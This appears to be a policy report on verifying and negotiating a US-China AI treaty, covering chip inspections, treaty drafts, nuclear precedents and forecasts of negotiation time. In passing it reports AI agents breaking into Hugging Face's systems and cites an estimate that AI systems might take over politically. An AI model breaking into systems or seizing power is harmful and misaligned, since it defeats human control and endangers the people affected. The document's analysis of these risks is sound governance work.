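- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do.
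- Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

Their results differ sharply by type of agreement:

| Agreement | Verifiable now | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
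| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Perhaps |
| Regulating computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that gives away knowledge or chips must accept the risk that the recipient will misuse them. Preparation helps rules on data centres most. One of the study's schemes would put simple verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could test claims without exposing secrets. The Oxford group says a working large-scale system of this kind "may take a few years of intense effort". Nobody has built one, so this is the specialists' judgement, and the effort has barely begun.

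Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they surveyed need years of research before they are ready. They still think states could verify many agreements soon, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. Fist similarly thinks existing chip features and human inspectors could support a basic system within a year, though someone determined to tamper with the chips could break it easily.

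New chip designs would take longer. Engineers must settle a design about a year before production starts, and Fist expects at least another year to pass before the new chips make up most of the world's computing power. Nobody has a finished design yet, and once one exists, it would take at least two years to reach that point.

Baker asked whether AI inspections would demand more of states than nuclear inspections did. Considering only training on large numbers of specialised chips, he concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than ones states had already managed. For example, data centre owners may not want to reveal where their sites are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He roughly calculated that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those of the IAEA's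 system.

His conclusion depends on engineers developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited system that they can expand quickly when they want to. He also warned that states were likely to accept less cost and intrusion for AI, which they treated as a lower security priority in 2023.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* is more doubtful, because stronger checks reveal more secrets and protecting those secrets leaves more doubt about cheating. Inspectors who use better AI to analyse their measurements may learn things the other side never agreed to show them. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand stricter checks. How much doubt to accept is a political choice, as it was when the United States wanted seven test-ban inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three.

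This is a good reason not to expect technology alone to produce an agreement. But a well-chosen measurement can sometimes reduce the conflict, as neutron counts did for Soviet missiles. Inspectors of AI chips would need an equally narrow measurement.

### Pilots, people and money

Engineers began to build and test parts of a verification system in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns some of the work to check it. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures, so its findings should be more useful than a company's own demonstration.

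The field is still small. Fist believes he has met nearly everyone working on the engineering, and estimates there are fewer than 50 of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has about 30 staff and a budget of about $15 million. The British government's research agency, ARIA, commissioned a study of secure devices for AI chips, according to the references in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026).

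Amodo reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Companies that want such tools could also pay for them. Fist suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could set up a data centre and practise checking each other's claims, which would give governments something to study.

Researchers from China, the United States and Britain have started to work together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) discusses three approaches, which rely on oversight, technical proof and the infrastructure AI runs on. According to the paper, the approaches vary in maturity and need more testing and contact with officials.

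Official cooperation is less advanced. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the alert channel between Washington and Beijing was not yet working. The channel and the planned exchange of testing methods could build useful contacts, though neither would let one country inspect the other's chips.

### Does AI give inspectors anything to measure?

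Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control for military AI. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on each side can check independently, but there is no equivalent way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. Some researchers study the inside of models to work out how they reach their answers, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

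Nobody can yet check whether a model is safe or obeys human commands, which is a strong objection to any treaty that requires either. The objection is weaker against limits on computing, because inspectors can measure the number of chips, the power they use and the data that passes between them. But those limits only roughly match the danger, so governments face a choice between rules they can check now and rules that match the danger better.

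Fujimoto and Benz also point out that private companies lead AI development, and that the technology may change greatly during a long negotiation. Arms control specialists therefore need help from people who understand current models. They need experts in chip security and cryptography just as much, because much of the unfinished work is in those fields. Scientists can also agree too soon, as the test-ban experts did in 1958.

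They accept that it may be too early for AI arms control. For now, they suggest confidence-building measures, in which countries share information about their military AI research without agreeing to limit it.

### Treaty drafts for a fast-changing technology

A treaty's limits could be out of date before governments ratified it. In a proposal published in November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, deal with this by making the limits adjustable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found, and they want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft sorts training runs by size:

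| Arithmetic operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would ban a new run of that size. Better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same number of operations, so the draft would let the parties change its thresholds after the agreement took effect. It would also restrict research into such algorithms. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could act quickly, but other countries would have much less say than under the Montreal Protocol.

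Any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to be in a monitored data centre. Sixteen chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need roughly two years to reach the banned level. They could pass the lower threshold in about a week, so the authorities would need other ways, such as whistleblowers, to discover unapproved runs of that size.

Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, and on-chip devices would later replace some of their visits. The agreement could start in stages, which fits Baker's finding that strong nuclear inspections followed weaker ones. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient today, but they acknowledge that further advances could undermine it and that the political will does not exist.

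*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) considers when such limits should end. None of the earlier treaties it examines named a goal that would end the whole agreement once reached. Most dealt mainly with how a dissatisfied member could leave.

Finke compares several conditions for relaxing limits on AI. A council of experts could decide that the risks had fallen enough, but governments might disagree with it or resent giving it so much power. A long period without AI accidents would be easier to check, but it would prove little about more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

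Finke recommends a five-year agreement that would limit AI from the start. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for allowing more powerful AI, covering loss of control, misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits for two more years or let them expire. The 1985 ozone convention also left difficult decisions until later, but it set no limits on CFCs in the meantime.

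A short term could also help governments reach a deal sooner, as Bearce and colleagues' study of fixed terms suggests. But developers who expected the limits to end could spend the five years preparing to rush ahead once they did, and governments might need further rules to prevent this.

Under Finke's proposal, a country could leave with four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. START required six months' notice. A short notice period makes hidden chips more dangerous, because a country that already had them could resume training soon after leaving.

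### What can start before governments agree

Much of the technical work needs only willing companies and research funding, but a working system would need access that only states can give:

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Work possible now | Access needed from states |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspections and chip counts** | Usable | Practice visits to companies | Entry to all large data centres |
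| **Location checks** | Available on some chips | Trying to fake a chip's location | Permission to check a rival's chips |
| **Records and repeated jobs** | Pilots | Trials on a few racks | Records of real work and a trusted place to check them |
| **Power measurements** | Prototype | Tests with disguised training | Sensors in working data centres |
| **Secure devices on chips** | Early designs | Building and attacking prototypes | Installation on a rival's chips |
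| **Secure model tests** | Limited versions | Developing better tests | The model itself |

The United States could also act alone by allowing exports of powerful chips to more countries if the chips had location checks. Fist says officials already have the legal authority to do this. More of the world's chips would then be ready for inspection if a treaty followed.

Practising inspections with companies would probably make governments more comfortable with them, as the trial visits to chemical plants did. It would be less useful for military and intelligence data centres, where even the kind of work being done may be secret. Rivals would also have to believe that what they learned was worth what they revealed. In September Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

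## Forecasts of how long an AI agreement would take

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on limits to AI training. The agreement he had in mind was demanding. It would ban training runs likely to produce powerful systems with goals their makers did not intend, and it would rely on inspectors, devices on chips and restrictions on exports to countries outside the agreement. His best guess was about four years from an event that may not have happened yet.

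### The starting point

Guest called that event a risk awareness moment. After it, a particular group, such as senior officials or the public, is so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme precautions become possible, though not inevitable. He preferred the term to "warning shot" because concern might build slowly, or follow a speech by an influential person rather than an accident.

He thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that the agreement would require such a moment among the policy elite of at least one of the two countries, and about a 60 per cent chance that it would require one among the public of at least one country. One worried government might be enough, since it could offer the other something in return for joining.

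The idea is hard to apply because nobody can observe that a precaution has become possible until a government seriously considers it. People can therefore disagree for years about whether it is possible yet.

### Five groups of past agreements

Guest started from history. He took the average time for five groups of agreements and gave each group a weight according to how relevant he thought it was:

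| Group | Weight | Average time | Years added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 years | 0.34 |
| First treaties on a category of nuclear weapons (SALT I, INF, Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 20% | 3.9 years | 0.78 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 years | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years | 0.58 |
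| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years | 0.96 |

The weighted average is about 4.5 years. The inspection agreements have a fifth of the weight but account for two fifths of the average, which would be 3.3 years without them. They are also timed differently, from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the date its inspection agreement took effect. Keeping them is still defensible, because an AI agreement would need inspections too.

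The times for the two multilateral groups come from Simonelli's data and run from the first written proposal to signature, while those for the nuclear treaties are measured from the start of formal talks. Some treaties appear in more than one group, which makes the spread of times look narrower than it is. Guest pointed this out and tried to allow for it by judgement.

All five groups contain only agreements that states reached. Guest looked for figures on how often proposed agreements come about, found none, and was more than 90 per cent confident that nobody had published a good dataset.

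### How he got from 4.5 years to four

Guest's largest adjustment was for fear. He expected leaders who had just become seriously worried about AI to negotiate faster than the leaders in his historical groups. But he thought they might stall to keep their options open while they learned which precautions worked best.

He made a medium-sized adjustment for better technology, such as language models that could suggest compromises, and a small one for work that experts could do in advance. He made two small adjustments in the other direction, because AI is somewhat harder to verify than many of the weapons in his groups and because international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War.

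His final estimate was about four years from the risk awareness moment to a signed agreement, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight years. This includes the wait for formal talks to open, which he expected to last only months.

Guest also gave a 70 per cent chance that the agreement would be fully in force, or that governments would mostly be following it informally, within six months of signature. This is optimistic but not absurd, since three of the seven main nuclear treaties (the partial test ban, SALT I and the INF Treaty) took effect within about six months of an agreed text. He assumed that negotiators would work out the verification details during the talks. In that case, engineers would have to start building the verification system early, because a large-scale one may take several years.

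### The chance that talks would begin

The four-year estimate applies only if the two governments negotiate seriously. Guest put the chance of that at about 40 per cent, even after risk awareness moments among officials and the public in both countries. He also assumed that at least ten experienced people would be working mainly on the agreement.

He reached this figure by estimating a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some allies would informally agree on what they wanted and, if they did, a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would follow (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42). By "serious" he meant talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first.

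Guest imagined a roughly lognormal distribution around a typical wait of four years, in which a wait of two years is as likely as a wait of eight. About half of the serious negotiations would therefore finish within four years. Combined with the 40 per cent, this gives about a 20 per cent chance of a signed agreement within four years of the moment.

### The Bristol estimate

A follow-up from the Bristol AI Safety Centre gave at least a 40 per cent chance that there would be enough time to reach a useful agreement. Its author estimated when American and Chinese officials would have a risk awareness moment, added Guest's four years, and considered when an agreement would stop being useful.

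The author acknowledged that almost every step was a guess, and put the chance that American officials were already having their moment in 2023 at 44 per cent. For Chinese officials, the summary gives 54 per cent and the main text 57 per cent. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty, but it suggests that the individual percentages are not very reliable. The author would have guessed one or two years for the negotiations, and used four only because Guest had studied the question for longer.

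The author thought an agreement might lose its value in three ways:

- AI might stop depending on large numbers of chips, so that limits on chips no longer worked (20 to 40 per cent likely).
- AI systems might take over politically within a year of the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that raises world economic growth to more than 20 per cent a year (over 80 per cent).
- Economies might come to depend on AI so heavily that governments could no longer regulate it, perhaps two years before transformative AI (60 to 80 per cent).

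For the date of transformative AI, the author used a 2023 review of forecasts with a median of 2045. If the moment came in 2026, negotiations took four years and inspections took another year to start, the agreement would be working in 2031, twelve years before the economy became too dependent on AI to regulate. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, the agreement would come too late. The author did not show how these possibilities combine into 40 per cent.

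The figure also covers only whether there would be enough time. If there is a 40 per cent chance of serious talks and a 40 per cent chance of enough time, the chance of both is about 16 per cent, assuming neither affects the other.

### What the Bristol author expected by 2026

The author gave a 60 per cent chance that the moment would arrive by 2026 if it had not already arrived in 2023. Combined with the 44 per cent chance that it had already arrived in the United States, this implies a 78 per cent chance that American officials would have had their moment by now (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.6).

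The author listed events that might bring it about, and most have happened. OpenAI has released GPT-5, and AFP reported in September 2026 that the company had begun to release GPT-6. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and leading figures in the industry have called for slower development.

The summer's incidents have not led to the expected change in policy. Governments responded with a voluntary accord and an alert channel, but neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed limits on training. The author was right about the triggers but seems to have been too optimistic about their effect. The author also doubted the forecast on two grounds that have held up better: AI safety might get caught up in party politics, and governments might value AI too much to restrict it.

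### Fifty years or less than five

Some people think the whole process would take far longer. In October 2022, Rob Bensinger and Haydn Belfield argued about this in the comments on *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (So8res, 2022), an online essay about who should control advanced AI.

Bensinger thought most hopes for governance depended on having something like fifty years in which people would experiment with human-level AI, live through several disasters, correct their first responses and agree on what to do. He expected perhaps five years, or only one, between AI matching the best human scientists and far surpassing them.

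Belfield replied that fifty years was "a bit pessimistic". Strategists had worked out the main ideas about deterrence around 1960, and governments had turned them into treaties by 1972. He thought two countries could agree on arms control with monitoring in less than five years.

Bensinger's figure of fifty years covers the whole process of learning about a danger and building a consensus, while Belfield's figure of five years covers the negotiations. Even Belfield's example took about twelve years from idea to treaty.

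His five-year figure also fits some treaties much better than others. SALT I, which had no inspections, took two and a half years, but the INF Treaty and START, which had them, took six and nine years.

Belfield compared 2022 to early 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis and the direct line between Washington and Moscow. By that comparison, AI diplomacy has been slower than nuclear diplomacy. The direct line came about a year and a half after early 1962, but the United States and China agreed on an alert channel almost four years after Belfield wrote. SALT I followed the direct line by nine years. If a comparable AI treaty followed the alert channel by the same interval, it would arrive in 2035.

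### Four years set against forecasts of advanced AI

Guest's range gives these dates for a signed agreement:

| Risk awareness moment | After two years | After four years | After eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2025 | 2027 | 2031 |
| 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 |

The 2023 row already looks doubtful, because Guest expected talks to open within months of the moment and none had opened by December 2026. Either the moment did not come in 2023, or it came and governments chose not to negotiate.

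Several current forecasts would leave very little time to reach an agreement. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

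Other forecasts give much later dates. In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job. It has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

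These forecasts describe different achievements, and none gives the exact date after which an agreement would be useless, but they can still show how much each assumption matters. The table below uses Guest's distribution to give the chance that governments sign an agreement before advanced AI arrives. The first row assumes a risk awareness moment at the end of 2026, a typical wait of four years and a 40 per cent chance of serious talks. Each later row changes one assumption.

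| Assumption changed | Advanced AI at the end of 2028 | Advanced AI at the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 33% |
| The moment came at the end of 2023 | 28% | 39% |
| The typical wait is two years | 20% | 40% |
| Serious talks are certain | 5% | 83% |

The arrival date of advanced AI most affects the chance of reaching an agreement beforehand if that date could be as early as 2028. If advanced AI arrives in 2032 instead, the chance rises from 2 to 33 per cent. A delay until 2050 would add only another seven points, because the chance of an agreement can't exceed the 40 per cent chance that serious talks begin. So for people who expect advanced AI soon, what matters most is when it arrives and how fast governments could negotiate, while for those who expect it in the 2030s or later, whether governments will negotiate at all matters more.

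The calculation treats the assumptions as independent, but they probably are not. Very fast progress could frighten governments into starting earlier, but could also convince each one that it is about to win.

### Reasons the wait could be shorter

An AI agreement might need few parties, and trade talks with fewer parties tend to finish sooner. The United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power for advanced AI, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). But Guest doubted that China would accept a deal that left out American allies capable of building advanced AI, such as Britain. He thought the United States would probably have to consult those allies first, which would add a round of bargaining.

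Experts have also started drafting AI treaties and working on verification. Similar preparation helped the negotiators of the comprehensive test ban, but the 1946 plan for atomic energy failed despite it. The preparation for AI has gaps. At a meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026, participants said that policymakers often do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules. AI developers, in turn, often know little about how nuclear forces operate (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

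Frightening incidents can make governments act faster, as Chernobyl did. But the quick agreements after Chernobyl and the break-in at Hugging Face required little of those who accepted them, so they are poor evidence of how long it would take to agree on a treaty that would stop companies from training their best models.

Negotiators could also use AI to compare drafts, search for compromises and test whether a proposed rule has loopholes. This would help most where the subject is complicated, and much less where a government understands the terms and is holding out for better ones, as in Fearon's model. Each side might also distrust suggestions from an AI system that its rival had built, particularly in talks about whether such systems are safe.

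In his chapter for the 2025 collection, Fearon himself argues that AGI will not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. If leaders believed him, they would fear falling behind less and could accept limits more easily. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, warns that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true.

### Reasons it could be longer, or never end

Companies build most advanced AI, whereas the first nuclear weapons were built by governments, which could decide by themselves to stop. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. An AI treaty would therefore require each government to restrain some of its most valuable companies, which can lobby against the treaty before it is signed and again before it is ratified.

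AI is also in wide commercial use. Nuclear power stations can run without the steps needed to make a bomb, so inspectors can look for those steps. Peaceful and dangerous AI cannot be separated in this way. Klyman and Piliero note that a system for designing medicines might also help someone make a nerve toxin. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors could tell military from civilian uses only by looking deep into a country's military and economic secrets.

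To get around this problem, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would make military systems easy to recognise, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that outsiders could check. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets. Negotiating among a small group could be quicker than writing a universal treaty, but an army that benefits from disguising its systems would have little reason to label them.

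Once someone releases a trained model, anyone can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards. The copies remain after a treaty takes effect, so delay does more harm than it did with missiles, which the superpowers could still count and destroy after nine years of talks. A late AI agreement may be able to control only the next generation of models.

Rivalry could prevent talks altogether. Boudreaux and colleagues, covered in Hatz's (2025) review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what stability would mean. If they are right, progress toward an agreement could begin on Guest's timeline and then stall, because frightened officials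 on both sides might still want opposite things.

AI also changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Nuclear negotiators in 1991 were still discussing missiles much like those of 1982. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so an AI treaty that took nine years from then would be ready in 2032.

### What the nuclear analogy can be used for

Many critics think these differences make nuclear history a bad guide to AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. AI has many more uses than nuclear technology. Governments can't withhold any ingredient of AI as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium, because smugglers have moved advanced chips to China and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

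Supporters of limits on chips can partly answer these criticisms. Baker concluded that inspectors could verify large training runs if they concentrated on hardware and prepared early. The critics' points about smuggling and algorithms show that developers could partly evade such limits, which would need tightening over time, but even imperfect limits could slow the largest projects.

In a more general reply, Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many do not depend on a close similarity between the two. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe how rivals behave. Others identify mistakes to avoid, such as the terms of the Baruch Plan, or show that governments have seriously considered radical ideas before. Finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

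This is a good defence of studying the history, but not of forecasts like Guest's, because the analogy is weakest when people use it to predict dates. Borrowing an average of 3.4 years requires the new negotiations to resemble the old ones in whatever made them fast or slow, such as the number of parties, the difficulty of inspection and how much the parties lose by giving something up, whereas borrowing a concept from the Cold War requires only that the concept be helpful.

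Other models give no clearer an idea than nuclear treaties of how long an AI agreement would take. AI Frontiers recommends learning from the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Law of the Sea Convention, among others. Governments wrote the treaty that created the aviation body at a five-week conference in 1944. The Law of the Sea conference opened in 1973, and delegates took more than eight years to agree on a text, which took effect in 1994.

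Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements that restrict behaviour rather than technology. One example they give is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules to help American and Soviet warships avoid dangerous encounters. The United States suggested talks in 1968, delegations first met in October 1971, and the two governments signed the following May. A comparable AI agreement might require countries to give notice of large training runs or report dangerous incidents. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting also discussed gradual steps of this kind. Such steps could be agreed well within Guest's four years, but a country could still carry out a dangerous training run after giving notice of it.

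### Slowing development to gain time

If negotiations cannot go faster, governments could try to slow AI down, and some proposals would use the agreement itself to do this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty requiring strict oversight of any training run above a certain size. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The MIRI treaty draft goes further and would halt progress towards superintelligence.

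A slowdown before any treaty could also increase the chance of getting one. Extra time helps most when the talks are likely to be in their middle years. The earlier calculation assumes a risk awareness moment at the end of 2026. If advanced AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2029, a one-year delay doubles the chance of an agreement in time, from 10 to 20 per cent. If it would otherwise arrive at the end of 2033, the same delay adds less than two percentage points.

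The slowdown would be difficult because rivals would have to agree to it too. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors, and a country may fear the same. Guest also noted that campaigners who frighten officials to get talks started sooner might instead persuade them to launch a crash programme, as Szilard's warning helped to do in 1939.

The Cold War provides one example of a pause during negotiations. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, soon after test-ban talks opened, without signing anything. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in the meantime. So rivals can hold back informally for long enough to matter, but in this case the talks continued for almost two years after the pause ended.

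Experts also disagree about whether slower development would be safer. Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger because the race leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk comes from a long period in which countries do not know how close their rivals are to AGI, and that faster, more open development could be more stable. Her argument is weakest where competition makes developers secretive, since the race would then be fast but not open. It still suggests that a slowdown should include some exchange of information, or suspicion could grow during the talks.

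### The risk of fixing the wrong limits

A limit that governments choose early may not fit later technology. If the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model of a given ability halved each year, a limit fixed at the start of negotiations would, after four years, allow models that would originally have taken 16 times as many operations. After eight years, it would allow models that would have taken 256 times as many. If developers found a route to advanced AI that needed few chips, inspectors could be measuring the wrong thing.

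An early limit can also be too strict, as the recombinant DNA rules turned out to be. An international treaty would be harder to relax than those rules were, especially if some members benefited from keeping their rivals bound by it. AI Frontiers adds that work on nuclear-style institutions takes time and effort away from standards that could be useful sooner.

The usual answer is to make the limits adjustable, as governments did in the Montreal Protocol. *International Agreements on AI Safety* also calls for a flexible structure that can adapt to new research. This deals with much of the problem, but even governments that accept today's limit must then agree on who may change it, by what majority and on whose evidence. The United States and China would each want the power to block changes that favoured the other, and if both had it, the limits might be as hard to adjust as fixed ones.
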